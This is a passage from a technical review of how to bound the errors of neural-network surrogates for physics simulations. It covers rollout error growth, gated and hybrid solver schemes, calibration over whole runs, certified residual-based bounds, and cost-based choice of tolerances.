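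This bound holds with 95% coverage for a single step that starts from a solver field, and only the first step of a rollout starts from one. The second starts from the surrogate's own output, which is slightly wrong, and by step 500 the input may be unlike any field in the calibration set. The inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Exchangeability also fails when an optimiser proposes designs, but in a rollout the unfamiliar inputs come from the surrogate itself.

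The bound would be of little use even if the inputs stayed familiar. About 50 of the 1,000 steps would have errors above 0.5 °C. The errors in the other 950 could add up to 475 °C if each were 0.5 °C, all had the same sign, and nothing damped them.

### How errors add up

If each step adds an error of typical size e with a random sign, the errors partly cancel and the total after n steps is typically e√n. If every error has the same sign, the total is e × n. With an error of 0.001% per step, 10,000 steps give about 0.1% in the random case and 10% in the biased one. The usual calibration score is an absolute difference, so it is the same in both cases. The engineer can tell them apart by dividing the average signed error by the average size of the errors. A ratio near 0 means that the errors mostly cancel, and a ratio near 1 or −1 means that nearly all of them have the same sign.

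The physics also acts on errors that are already there. Heat conduction smooths them out, while a chaotic flow magnifies them. Wei, List and colleagues (2025), in *INC*, write the total error as the sum of the new errors from every step, each multiplied by the amplification in all the steps that follow. In the simplest case, every step multiplies the existing error by the same factor a and adds a new error e of the same sign. The total after k steps is then

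e × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1))

With e = 0.001% and 1,000 steps, the total error is 0.1% for a = 0.99 and 1% for a = 1. For a = 1.01 it is about 2,100%, which is far too large for a small-error formula to apply. A surrogate with the same calibrated one-step bound could therefore be harmless in one simulation and useless in another.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow even with a perfect solver. Duraisamy tested a neural operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem, and found that the operator's errors typically grew a few times faster than such differences grow in the system itself, so chaos alone does not explain the error growth.

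Wei and colleagues use their formula to decide where to put a learned correction to a coarse solver. If the correction changes the state directly, its full error is added to the state. If it enters the equation as a source term, the solver multiplies the error by the time step, which is usually much smaller than 1. This advantage depends on both kinds of correction having errors of the same absolute size. A source term must be larger to have the same effect on the state, so if the two have the same percentage error, most of the advantage disappears. In their experiments, the source term improved long-run accuracy (R²) by up to 158.7%.

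### A surrogate inside a collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda used a neural network to replace one routine in a simulation of a dying star, whose core collapses until it reaches the density of an atomic nucleus and rebounds. The routine calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy and momentum in every grid cell at every step. It takes 0.34 milliseconds per cell, more per call than any other physics routine in the program. It needs only the state of that one cell, which makes it easy to replace.

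The routine takes a much smaller share of the total runtime than its time per call suggests. It takes 16.9% of the time on the processor that determines the program's runtime, so even a perfect surrogate that took no time to run could make the program only about 1.2 times as fast. Thümmler and Kuroda had planned for a factor of 2.7 because they had treated the time per call as a share of the runtime. One of their networks was 5.8 times as fast per call as the solver, but the program ran at about the same speed as before.

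A network trained on 2.74 million logged solver calls predicted the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) with an R² of 0.98 on held-out calls, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. But when the network was used inside the simulation, it crashed the run within two steps.

The cause was the network's prediction of the matter's energy. The routine leaves this energy unchanged to machine precision in 59% of calls and never changes it by more than 0.03%. The network's typical error was about 5,500 times the typical change. The program then calculates the density from the energy, and a 5% energy error made the density fall by a factor of 100 within one or two steps. Thümmler and Kuroda solved this by having the network predict the electron fraction and entropy, then calculating the energy from them with the program's own formulas. The run then lasted 102 steps.

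After that, a slower drift ended the runs. The states that the simulation visited were 73 times as far from the training data as real states were from one another. The entropy reached 62, although it never exceeded 7.8 in the solver's data. More solver data did not help, because no real run contains such states. Recording the states that the network had led the simulation into, running the solver on them and retraining extended the run to 557 steps. With an added training penalty on the network's sensitivity to its own output, five separately trained networks lasted a median of 1,086 steps, but the collapse takes 53,203 steps to reach the rebound. After the rebound, the same retraining cut the average run from 64 steps to 6.

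Accuracy on held-out calls did not predict how long a run would last. Among 14 networks, the rank correlation between error and run length was −0.04 after controlling for the two types of training data. Two versions of one network differed by 3% in error, but one lasted 56 steps and the other 397. So a tighter error bound on single calls would not have been a reason to expect a longer run.

### Adding a gate to the simulation

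Thümmler and Kuroda then added a gate that sends unfamiliar cells to the solver. It measures how far a cell's state is from the centre of the training data, relative to the spread of the data in each direction (the *Mahalanobis distance*). The gate detected large errors with an AUC of 0.996, but for the small errors that cause the drift its AUC was only 0.66, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

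The gate stopped the crashes but deferred almost everything, with a median deferral rate of 96.8% in the main test. Two other networks had deferral rates of 98.1% and 99.7%, though one survived four times as long as the other without a gate. A better detector, based on ensemble disagreement, still deferred 94%. The deferral rate depended mostly on how far the simulation had moved from the training data, so a better network hardly reduced it.

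According to the break-even formula in the section on costs, this gate would have saved time only if it deferred less than 53% of cells. From their measured run times and deferral rate, Thümmler and Kuroda calculated that the gated program ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times the speed of the original. A much simpler gate would have raised the break-even rate to 98%, about the same as the deferral rate they measured. They estimate that even a gate that took no time would make the program only 0.2% to 0.3% faster.

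A gated run and a solver-only run started from the same state and ran for 6,000 steps. The gate sent 99.88% of cells to the solver, and the gated run never crashed, but it became inaccurate. The error in its central density stayed below 0.2% for about 600 steps, then grew linearly to 19.9%, as a steady bias would produce. On data from six other stars, the ratio of average signed error to average error size for the electron fraction was 0.60 to 0.85, which also suggests bias.

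The solver could not repair the density because it starts from whatever state it receives. If the density it receives is 5% too low, it correctly calculates the next step for a star with the wrong density. Deferring a case to the solver therefore does not remove earlier errors here, whereas for the brackets a solver run replaces the wrong answer entirely.

All the timing and closed-loop results come from one program, run only on CPUs, and from one star of 9.6 solar masses. Data from other stars were used only to test the bias. The density comparison ended well before the rebound, so how the error grows after that is unknown. The replaced routine could take a larger share of the runtime in another program. Thümmler and Kuroda describe a simulation of nuclear burning by Fan and colleagues in which the reactions took 59.5% of the runtime and a network made that part 3.1 to 3.5 times as fast.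 By the speed-up formula, that would make the whole program about 1.7 times as fast, though Fan and colleagues reported no overall time. Thümmler and Kuroda found no published case in which replacing a routine that took a minor share of the runtime had measurably sped up a whole simulation.

### Alternating between solver and surrogate

A surrogate can also take over entire time steps, with occasional returns to the solver. Duraisamy describes a cycle of K surrogate steps followed by M solver steps. If the surrogate's time is negligible, the speed-up is (K + M)/M, so 30 surrogate steps and 10 solver steps give a factor of 4. The growth of the error limits how large K can be. If the surrogate starts with an error of 0.1% in a chaotic system and the user tolerates 5%, the error can grow 50-fold before reaching the limit. This takes about 3.9 times the period in which errors grow by a factor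 of e (2.7). If the surrogate's errors grow at three times the system's own rate, K is three times smaller.

Duraisamy argues that the solver steps also restore the fine detail that neural networks tend to smooth away. But solver steps cannot remove an error in the large-scale state unless the physics damps it. In the star simulation, using the solver for one step in every 50 did not change when the run crashed, at about step 557. In another test, after the rebound, the solver calculated the neutrino radiation only every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Those runs finished, but their central densities were at least a hundred million times too low. Duraisamy calls it an open question under what conditions such schemes can provably bound the error over long times.

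#### Learning when to call the solver

In *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*, Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose between surrogate and solver at each step. Their system, HyPER, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the choices by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward falls as the run's error grows and as the share of solver steps moves away from a chosen target, here 30%. The main test simulated a rising plume of smoke for 20 steps on a 64 × 64 grid.

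HyPER's total error over the run was on average 68% lower than that of networks working alone, but this average includes a pretrained model, used without further training, whose error was 14 times that of the best network. HyPER's error was 47% lower than the best network's. Calling the solver the same number of times at random steps gave an error 40% lower than the best network's, and HyPER beat random calls in only 57% of the runs. Most of the gain therefore came from using the solver for 30% of the steps, regardless of which steps they were.

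Choosing which steps to send to the solver mattered more when errors were concentrated at certain times. In one test, the upper boundary opened for a few steps and smoke escaped, which the surrogate had never seen. HyPER's error was 39% lower than with random solver calls, and it had the lower error in 80.5% of the runs. Srikishan and colleagues compare HyPER with other networks and do not report a speed-up over the solver alone. With 30% of steps going to the solver, the speed-up could be at most 3.3 times.

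#### Switching on the equation residual

*ANCHOR* needs no trained policy, because it checks the surrogate against the equation. Substituting the predicted state into the equation leaves a remainder, the *residual*, which would be zero for an exact solution. The method divides the size of the residual by the size of the solution to get r, and keeps a running average η:

new η = a × r + (1 − a) × old η

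The constant a is between 0.001 and 0.1, so the average still reflects values from many steps back. When η passes a threshold, the solver replaces the surrogate for a fixed number of steps, such as 10, and then the surrogate resumes. The tests cover only *dissipative* systems, in which the solution fades over time, so the threshold falls too. With a fixed threshold, the solver took over too late.

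On a one-dimensional test equation, the running average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error over time, compared with 0.744 for the residual at each step. A high correlation is easier to get when both curves rise steadily through the run, and it does not convert η into an error in degrees or megapascals. Under the method's theory, converting η to those units requires dividing it by the rate at which the physics damps errors, which the user has to know.

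The published timings for two sample runs of each equation give the following speeds relative to the solver alone.

| Equation | Solver alone | Surrogate and solver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, one dimension | 0.15–0.16 s | 0.16–0.22 s | 0.7–1.0 |
| Burgers, two dimensions | 7.9 s | 4.1–4.8 s | 1.6–1.9 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 3.1–3.2 s | 1.0 s | 3.1–3.2 |
| Cahn–Hilliard (separating phases) | 12.4–12.5 s | 8.1–8.9 s | 1.4–1.5 |
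| Navier–Stokes (two-dimensional flow) | 1,467–1,488 s | 817–826 s | 1.8 |
| Heat conduction, three dimensions | 2.7 s | 1.0–1.1 s | 2.5–2.6 |

On the Navier–Stokes flow, the surrogate alone takes less than a second, so solver steps and residuals take up nearly all of the remaining 820 seconds. Compared with the surrogate alone, the combined method cut the peak error by about a third on Allen–Cahn and by about 80% on two-dimensional Burgers. The combined method kept the error within limits only with surrogates that predict the rate of change and leave the time-stepping to a standard formula. With networks that predict the next state directly, solver calls reduced the error but did not stop it from growing.

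These comparisons do not include a coarser solver with the same error as the combined method. On Allen–Cahn, where that error peaked at around 15%, the solver took 200 internal steps for each stored step. A less accurate solver might have closed some of the gap, as in the survey by McGreivy and Hakim.

#### Switching off learned corrections in a climate model

In climate modelling, a 2023 experiment used a gate to make a simulation more accurate instead of faster. A network corrected a model with grid cells about 200 km wide at every step, to bring it closer to a simulation with 3 km cells. The corrections sometimes pushed the simulated atmosphere into states unlike the training data, where they became unreliable. A detector trained on temperature and humidity profiles switched the correction off in any column of air it classified as unlike that data.

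Over a simulated year, the simulation fell back to the uncorrected coarse model in 21% of columns. The error in average temperature high in the atmosphere fell by 62%, and the error in rainfall by 8%. The coarse model is stable on its own and has to run anyway, so falling back to it added no solver time.

#### What differs between the studies

| System | Role of the surrogate | Length of the test | Compared with | Result |
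|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thümmler and Kuroda | Replaces a routine with 16.9% of the runtime | Up to 6,000 steps | Solver alone | 0.94–0.96 times as fast |
| *ANCHOR* | Replaces whole time steps | 100–200 steps | Solver alone | 0.7–3.2 times as fast |
| Srikishan and colleagues | Replaces whole time steps | 20 steps | Other networks | 47% less error than the best |
| Climate correction | Corrects a coarse model | One simulated year | Same model, no detector | 62% less error in upper-air temperature |

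When a surrogate replaces whole steps, the rest of the program doesn't limit the speedup, which is the main reason such a scheme can be faster than the solver. The short tests also matter, because the star's density error was still below 0.2% after 600 steps, so a 200-step test would not have revealed a problem. The systems that gained speed also damp errors, whereas the star's density error did not shrink even when the solver handled nearly every cell.

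Duraisamy describes an ice-sheet simulation by He and colleagues in which a network replaces the calculation of ice velocity, which takes most of the computing time, while an ordinary solver tracks the ice thickness. The advantages are that the network never takes its own output directly as input and that the solver conserves the mass of the ice.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Treating a complete run as one calibration case restores the guarantee. In the welding example, the engineer draws 199 starting conditions at random from the range she means to simulate. For each, she runs both the solver and the surrogate for all 1,000 steps, feeding the surrogate's output back in as she will in use. The score is the largest temperature error at any step, and the 190th smallest score is her bound. For a new run drawn in the same way, the error stays within the bound at every step with at least 95%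 probability.

The rank argument works as it did for a single stress, because each run has one score and the runs are exchangeable, even though the steps within a run are not. The calibration runs include the accumulated errors and the unfamiliar states that the surrogate creates, so she needs no separate correction for either. A crashed run gets an infinite score, so her bound is finite as long as no more than 9 of the 199 runs crash.

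As with whole fields, calibrating on the largest error in each run takes no more calibration runs for 1,000 steps than for one. Errors usually grow during a run, so a single bound for all steps will be too wide at the start. Dividing each step's error by its typical size at that step, estimated from other runs, gives a band that widens with time.

If the decision depends on one number, such as the highest temperature at a corner, she can score only the error in that number and accept or defer whole runs by the width or limit rule. The solver has to start a deferred run from the beginning, because continuing from the surrogate's state would carry over the surrogate's error.

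The same method works for a program that mixes solver and surrogate steps. The threshold in *ANCHOR* and the learned policy in HyPER have no coverage guarantee, but the engineer could freeze either scheme and calibrate a bound by comparing its complete runs with complete solver runs. Calibrating on shorter stretches that each start from a solver state would take less time, but that bound would hold only for the first stretch, because later ones start from states that the surrogate has affected.

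Each calibration case requires a full solver run, so running 199 cases can take more time than the surrogate saves. On the Navier–Stokes flow, the combined method takes 55% as long as the solver. Each calibration case requires running both, so it would take about 680 further simulations to recover the calibration time, not counting the training runs. For the star, simulating a collapse to the rebound takes about three hours at 0.2 seconds per step, so 199 solver runs would take 25 days. The saving is at most 16.9% per run, so even a surrogate that took no time to run would need more than 2,000 later simulations to make up for the calibration.

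The bound also applies only up to the last calibrated step. The star's density error would have looked negligible in a calibration over 600 steps, but it was 100 times larger by step 6,000. A bound calibrated for 1,000 steps covers any shorter run, but calibrating for a longer run requires new solver runs of the full length.

A change to the program after calibration can also invalidate the bound, even if it seems trivial. Thümmler and Kuroda ran the same network with two versions of its evaluation code whose results differed only by rounding. The simulation ran past 2,000 steps with one version and crashed at step 293 every time with the other.

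## Error bounds computed from the equations

The bounds described so far come from a surrogate's errors on other cases, and they lose their guarantee when the new case is unlike those cases. If the surrogate predicts a whole field, rather than only a quantity such as peak stress, an engineer can instead substitute that field into the equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them. For some problems, she can then calculate an *a posteriori error bound*, which bounds the error of that one prediction. She needs no calibration set or assumption about which designs she screens.

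### Small residuals and large errors

The bound starts from the *residual*, the remainder that *ANCHOR* monitors during a simulation. Suppose the equations are linear, Au = f, where A is a matrix, f is the load and u is the exact solution. A prediction v then has the residual

r = f − Av = A(u − v)

A small residual does not guarantee a small error. Take the two equations

1 × x = 1

0.001 × y = 0.001

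The exact answer is x = 1 and y = 1. The prediction x = 1, y = 0 has a residual of only 0.001, although y is wrong by 1. The prediction x = 0.999, y = 1 has the same residual and an error of 0.001. The factors 1 and 0.001 are the eigenvalues of A. An error in y shrinks by a factor of 1,000 on its way into the residual, so recovering it means dividing by 0.001. In general,

‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / s

where s is the smallest singular value of A, the smallest factor by which A can scale an error.

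In the bracket, the residual is the force left unbalanced at each point. A slender arm bends sideways under very little force, so a large error in its sideways displacement leaves only a small unbalanced force. Near buckling, the stiffness in that direction approaches zero, and the residual is almost useless for estimating the error.

*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to explain a common failure in several methods that adjust a network's prediction until the residual is small. When s is tiny, as in high-frequency waves and low-viscosity flow, these methods can reach low residuals and still have large errors. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that solve equations, notes that residuals also have a floor that depends on the grid resolution, so a lower residual need not mean a lower error.

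### Conformal prediction on residuals

*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the equation's residual instead of the surrogate's error. The method runs the surrogate on a sample of inputs, estimates the derivatives in the equation by finite differences, and ranks the residuals. Calibration needs no solver runs because the exact solution has a residual of zero. In one version, the score is the largest scaled residual anywhere in the field. The engineer accepts a new prediction if its score is at most q, a cutoff taken from the ranked scores, and otherwise runs the solver.

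With probability at least 1 − α, the next prediction's residual will be at most q. This guarantee does not bound the prediction's difference from the solver's answer. By the rank argument, a rule with α = 0.05 rejects about 5% of predictions on familiar cases, regardless of how accurate the surrogate is. The main experiments also leave out the initial and boundary conditions, so a wave surrogate that returned zero everywhere would satisfy the wave equation exactly and have zero residual.

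Gopakumar and colleagues tested three surrogates on starting conditions from the training range and from a different range, with a target of about 95%.

| Problem | Growth in error outside the training range | Residual coverage, inside | Residual coverage, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 138 times | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Fluid flow | 35 times | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Magnetised plasma | 21 times | 95.5% | 95.7% |

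Coverage stayed the same while the predictions became far worse. Ordinary conformal intervals also kept their coverage outside the range, which suggests that both methods were recalibrated there. Recalibration requires no solver runs when the score is a residual, but an engineer would have to notice that q had grown. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to the residual and are difficult to convert into bounds on the physical quantities.

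The residual is more useful for ranking cases. *NeuroForge* (2026) found that the residual of the steady flow equations reliably indicated which predictions were wrong, although minimising it was a poor way to correct them. An engineer can use the residual as the difficulty estimate σ(x) and calibrate it against solver runs to get a bound in megapascals. The bound's guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

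### Adding a stability factor

To bound the error without calibration, she needs the factor 1/s, or a safe upper limit on it. Yang (2026), in *SL-GreenNet*, calculates it for a surrogate that predicts waves in a cavity with partly absorbing walls. The test accepts a prediction if

(norm of the inverse matrix) × (size of the residual) ≤ tolerance

In a circular cavity, the surrogate passed this test at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for all 32 wall settings that Yang sampled away from resonance. At a resonance, s falls to zero and no prediction can pass. Yang calls the result an estimate rather than a proof because both the matrix and the residual come from discretised equations.

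*Reduced-basis models* have used rigorous bounds of this kind for longer. Suppose a family of problems differs only in a few parameters, such as wall conductivities. The modeller runs the solver for some parameter values and extracts a small set of patterns, the basis, from the results. For new parameters, the reduced model finds the combination of patterns that best satisfies the equations, which means solving perhaps a hundred equations instead of a million. For heat flow and similar problems, the error bound is

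error ≤ (1/c) × √(sum over time steps of Δt × ‖residual‖²)

where Δt is the length of a time step and c measures how strongly the equations damp errors for the given parameters. After some preparation, a program can compute both c and the residuals without touching the full mesh. Multiplying the bound by the sensitivity of the quantity of interest to the field gives a bound on that quantity.

### From learned model to reduced model to solver

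The reduced model still has to step through time, which a network can skip. Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues (2022), in *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs*, train a learned model to predict the coefficients of the patterns. Its output is then a field of the same form as the reduced model's, and the same error bound applies to it. Each query goes through up to three stages:

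1. The learned model predicts the coefficients, and the program computes the error bound. If the bound is within the tolerance, the program accepts the prediction.
2. Otherwise, the program solves the reduced model and computes its bound. If that is within the tolerance, it accepts the answer and keeps it as training data for the learned model.
3. Otherwise, it runs the full solver, adds new patterns to the basis and updates both cheaper models.

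Every answer is within the tolerance of the solver's answer. This guarantee is deterministic and holds even if the training data are scarce or unrepresentative.

One test computed the average temperature in a room for 10,000 random combinations of 28 parameters, which described walls, doors and heaters. The full solver took 216 seconds per case, the reduced model 4.9 and the learned model 2.1. The program ran the full solver 12 times, all at the start. The learned model supplied 35.9% of the answers after its first training, 59.4% after the second and 97.6% after the third. By these averages, the study took roughly nine hours plus the time to build the basis, compared with 25 days for the solver alone. The reduced model alone would have taken about 14 hours, so it accounts for most of the saving.

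In a second test, an optimiser searched for the parameters of a chemical reactor that would reproduce a given output curve. One full solver run took 3.4 hours. Of the search's 157 evaluations, 4 used the full solver, 22 the reduced model and 131 the learned model. The search took just under 24 hours, while the solver alone would have taken 22 days. Designs chosen by an optimiser break the exchangeability that calibration requires, but they do not affect this bound. Haasdonk and colleagues note that training the learned model took about as much time as it saved in this test.

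The hierarchy works well only if a modest number of patterns can represent all the solutions. When the solution changes abruptly with the parameters, the program keeps calling the full solver, so its answers stay accurate but take as long as before. The reduced model also slows down as the basis grows. In nonlinear systems, the bound may hold only locally. *Residual-Certified Adaptive Tracking of Solution Manifolds in Parametric Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a residual threshold to decide when to call the solver, but the residual controls the error only where the solution branch is regular, which excludes points where branches meet, as in buckling.

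### Two fields that bracket the answer

These bounds limit the surrogate's distance from the full solver's answer, so they leave out the solver's own error. They are also only upper bounds, so a large value may mean that the prediction is bad or that the bound is loose. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) reports that lower bounds on the error of networks trained on the equations are still largely unexplored.

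*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) addresses both problems for one kind of equation. In pulsed field ablation, a doctor places an electrode against the heart and applies short high-voltage pulses, which kill tissue wherever the electric field is strong enough. The model calculates the electric potential around a metal electrode of radius 1.25 mm that sits in blood and touches heart muscle. The main quantity of interest is the impedance, the electrical resistance between the electrode and a distant ground.

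The method uses two classical principles about electrical power, which a small circuit can illustrate. A 1 Ω resistor is in series with a parallel pair of 2 Ω and 6 Ω resistors. The total resistance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 Ω, but suppose we can't calculate it.

- *Guess the potential.* Apply 1 V and guess that the junction is at 0.5 V. The three resistors would then use 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.042 = 0.417 W. The true potential uses the least power of any guess, so the resistance is at least 1²/0.417 = 2.4 Ω.
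- *Guess the current.* Send 1 A through the circuit and guess that it splits evenly. The resistors would use 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 W. The true current also uses the least power, so the resistance is at most 3 Ω.

Together, the two wrong guesses prove that the answer is between 2.4 and 3 Ω. A better split of 0.7 A and 0.3 A lowers the upper limit to 2.52 Ω.

For the electrode, the guesses are two fields. The first is a potential with exactly the right values on the electrode and the ground. The second is a current that conserves charge exactly and does not cross the insulating walls. Dovelos calls the pair a *certificate*, and any solver or surrogate may supply it. The impedance Z satisfies

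V² / (power of the potential) ≤ Z ≤ (power of the current) / I²

where V is the voltage and I is the total current leaving the electrode.

A theorem of Prager and Synge from 1947 also bounds the error of the fields. Let J be the exact current, Jᵥ the current that the guessed potential implies, and F the guessed current. Then

‖Jᵥ − J‖² + ‖J − F‖² = ‖Jᵥ − F‖²

This is Pythagoras' theorem. The two errors on the left are at right angles because the error in the potential vanishes on the electrode and the ground, and the error in the current has no sources and crosses no insulating wall. The right-hand side contains only the two guessed fields, so a program can compute it without knowing J. If it is large, at least one of the guesses is wrong. The width of the impedance interval depends on the square of the mismatch between the guesses, so a relative field error of 10⁻⁴ gives an interval about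 2 × 10⁻⁸ wide.

A separate program, the checker, reads the two fields and a specification of the problem. It confirms that the boundary values match exactly, then computes the bounds in arithmetic that also encloses rounding errors. For the solver's solution, it proves that the impedance is between 93.950274 and 93.950276 Ω.

This interval contains the exact solution of the stated equations, so it covers both the surrogate's error and the solver's error, whereas calibration covers only the surrogate's. It also catches faulty solvers, and the certificates exposed all five planted bugs described in the opening section. They would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself, such as a wrong conductivity.

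### Certified and conformal intervals on the same predictions

Dovelos then applied the checker to small networks that predict basis coefficients for both the potential and the current, much as in the hierarchy above. The boundary values are exact by construction, so every prediction is a valid certificate. Dovelos trained one network on 17 solutions, with the ratio of blood to tissue conductivity as input, and the other on 64, with the electrode's length as a second input. For comparison, Dovelos calibrated 90% conformal intervals for the impedance on 20 and 24 held-out cases from the training range.

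| Network | Tests | Certified intervals that contained the true value | Width of certified intervals | Conformal intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 6 inside the training range | 6 | up to 0.002% | 5 |
| One input | 6 outside | 6 | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs | 12 inside | 12 | up to 0.002% | 12 |
| Two inputs | 8 outside | 8 | 0.27–25% | 0 |

Inside the range, the conformal intervals contained the true value in 17 of 18 tests and were about as narrow as the certified ones. Outside it, they contained the true value in none of 14 tests, and the errors were at least nine times the calibrated half-width. Nothing in the conformal intervals indicated these failures, but the certified intervals widened. A gate that accepted certified intervals with widths up to 1% would have accepted all 18 predictions inside the range and at least two outside it, each with a valid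 bound.

The certified intervals outside the range were much wider than necessary, since the actual errors there were between 0.014% and 2.8%. The bounds were also looser for local quantities than for the impedance, because the checker uses the mismatch over the whole domain to bound the field in each small ring of tissue. For the two-input network, it could give both an upper and a lower bound on the depth of the destroyed tissue in only 6 of the 12 tests inside the range.

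The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly as a separate number. This prediction was off by 0.02% to 0.9% inside the range and by 19% to 140% outside it, and the checker refuted it in every test. The impedance calculated from the predicted potential was far more accurate.

### A neural operator whose valid bounds were useless

A network that predicts coefficients can only combine patterns from real solutions. Dovelos also trained a neural operator that predicts the value at every grid point without this restriction. On a typical test, its median error was 0.36 millivolts on a potential of up to 1 volt. All 20 certified intervals contained the true impedance, but they were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance.

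The grid caused most of this. The field changes sharply at the electrode's corners, so the grid has cells as thin as 1 nanometre, and these cells extend across the whole domain. An error of 0.1 millivolts in the predicted voltage across such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. The impedance depends on the square of the field, so these cells dominated the result. This is an extreme case of the magnified ripples that Duraisamy describes.

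Training on the power of the error instead of its size at each point helped, but not nearly enough. Converting the output to a mesh of 12,911 triangles that are tiny only near the corners helped more. The table gives the widths for the 12 tests inside the training range.

| Output grid | Training | Width relative to the impedance |
|---|---|---|
| Thin cells | Error at each point | 1,000–3,500 times |
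| Thin cells | Power of the error | 110–220 times |
| Triangles | Error at each point | 2.8–5.1% |
| Triangles | Power of the error | 0.89–1.37% |
| Triangles, larger network | Power of the error | 0.57–0.84% |

The larger network kept twice as many frequencies in each direction and trained on 256 solutions instead of 64. Quadrupling the training data made no difference for the smaller network. Dovelos trained each version only once, and trained some of the later ones after seeing results on the same tests.

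Outside the training range, the larger network's intervals were valid, but their widths ranged from 0.09 to 42 times the impedance. A gate would have sent all eight of these cases to the solver.

A certificate is therefore narrow only if the surrogate is accurate in the quantity that the bound measures. An engineer who wants to certify a neural operator should choose its output mesh and training loss with the bound in mind, and should check whether the surrogate saves any time. The operator took 0.27 seconds per prediction and the check about 1.1 seconds. FEniCSx, a standard solver package, solved the same problem on the same triangles in 0.7 seconds, and its certified interval was at least 200,000 times narrower.

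### Where certificates apply

The Prager–Synge theorem requires a linear, steady, elliptic problem, in which each point's value balances those around it. It covers heat conduction, electrostatics and the small elastic deformations of a bracket, but not turbulent flow or buckling. Dovelos expects the method to extend to three dimensions and to conductivities that rise with the field, but has not shown either.

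For the bracket, the engineer could certify how far the loaded end moves, because that depends on the stored energy, just as the impedance depends on the power. But she needs the peak stress at one corner, and a bound based on the mismatch over the whole part is weakest for a single small region.

The surrogate also has to supply both the potential and the current. If it predicts only the potential, a separate program can construct a matching current, but this takes about as long as running the solver.

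With small networks, the check takes up most of the run time, since a prediction takes about a millisecond and a check about a second. The check takes less time relative to the solver on larger problems. It took 15% as long as Dovelos's solver on a grid of 157,000 values and 4% as long on one of 6.3 million. Even at 4%, checking every case limits the speed-up to a factor of 25, however fast the surrogate is.

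*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) uses the network's weights to bound the residual over the whole domain, which avoids a separate check for each prediction. Where a stability factor exists, it converts the residual bound into an error bound. The computation takes up to a few hours on one graphics processor.

### Using a calibrated gate first

A calibrated gate takes almost no time per case, while a certificate takes longer but holds for the individual case. Neither Dovelos nor Haasdonk and colleagues tested the two together, but their running times suggest how an engineer could combine them. Suppose her limit applies to the deflection of the bracket's loaded end, her surrogate predicts both fields, and computing a certificate takes six minutes while the solver takes an hour. The limit rule with a 95% interval accepts 8,000 of her 10,000 designs.

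She first checks the other 2,000 designs, which takes 200 hours. If the certified interval lies on one side of the limit for half of them, she runs the solver on only 1,000, and the total falls from 2,000 hours to 1,200. A check takes a tenth as long as a solver run, so checking saves time whenever it settles more than a tenth of the deferred designs.

The extra step preserves the guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of all designs get a wrong verdict. A verdict based on a certificate is always right for the stated equations, so wrong verdicts can come only from the calibrated gate.

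Designs outside the calibrated range should skip the gate. The engineer can send them straight to the checker, and then to the solver if the certified interval is too wide.

Certificates could also replace most of the solver runs in a random audit of accepted designs. In the 160 solver hours that the earlier audit took, she could run 1,600 checks. If every check confirmed the surrogate's answer, she could claim a bad rate below 0.19% instead of 1.9%. She would still have to run the solver for any audited design whose certified interval was too wide to confirm or reject the surrogate's answer, because leaving those designs out would bias the audit towards easy cases.

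## Choosing tolerances and failure rates for safety-relevant use

The engineer has so far used a tolerance ε of 10 MPa and a miss rate α of 0.05. Calibration works for almost any values, so she has to choose them based on how she will use the stress, the consequences of a wrong acceptance, and how much computation a solver run takes.

### Setting the tolerance

An engineer needs a tolerance ε only if she uses the stress value itself, and she can set it by working backwards from the result she cares about. The fatigue life of a welded steel joint falls roughly with the cube of the stress, so a 5% error in stress changes the calculated life by about 15%. If she can accept that, ε is 10 MPa for a bracket at 200 MPa. For smooth unwelded parts, life can fall with roughly the tenth power of the stress, so keeping the change in life to 15% at the same stress requires an ε below 3 MPa.

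The total error allowance has to cover both the solver's error and the surrogate's. If an engineer trusts the solver to within 3 MPa and can tolerate 10 MPa in total, the surrogate's tolerance ε is 7 MPa. She should not raise ε by drawing on the safety factor in her design code, which is there for uncertain loads and materials.

### Setting α from the costs

For a pass-or-fail decision, α follows directly from the costs. Let c be the cost of a solver run and w the cost of a wrong verdict. Accepting a prediction has an expected cost of w times the chance that the verdict is wrong, so running the solver is worthwhile when that chance exceeds c/w.

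Suppose a solver run costs $20. If she passes a bracket that is too weak, a prototype fails on the test rig and she loses $2,000, so the break-even chance of passing a weak bracket is 1%. Suppose also that the surrogate's errors have the same distribution for all designs and are as likely to be too low as too high. Then the surrogate predicted too low a stress in half of the misses at each of her earlier bounds. The table adds an assumed 1% chance at 19 MPa.

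| Predicted stress | Distance below the limit | Chance that the bracket is too weak | Expected cost of passing it | Cost of a solver run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 MPa | 9 MPa | 5% | $100 | $20 |
| 238 MPa | 12 MPa | 2.5% | $50 | $20 |
| 231 MPa | 19 MPa | 1% | $20 | $20 |
| 225 MPa | 25 MPa | 0.5% | $10 | $20 |
| 210 MPa | 40 MPa | 0.25% | $5 | $20 |

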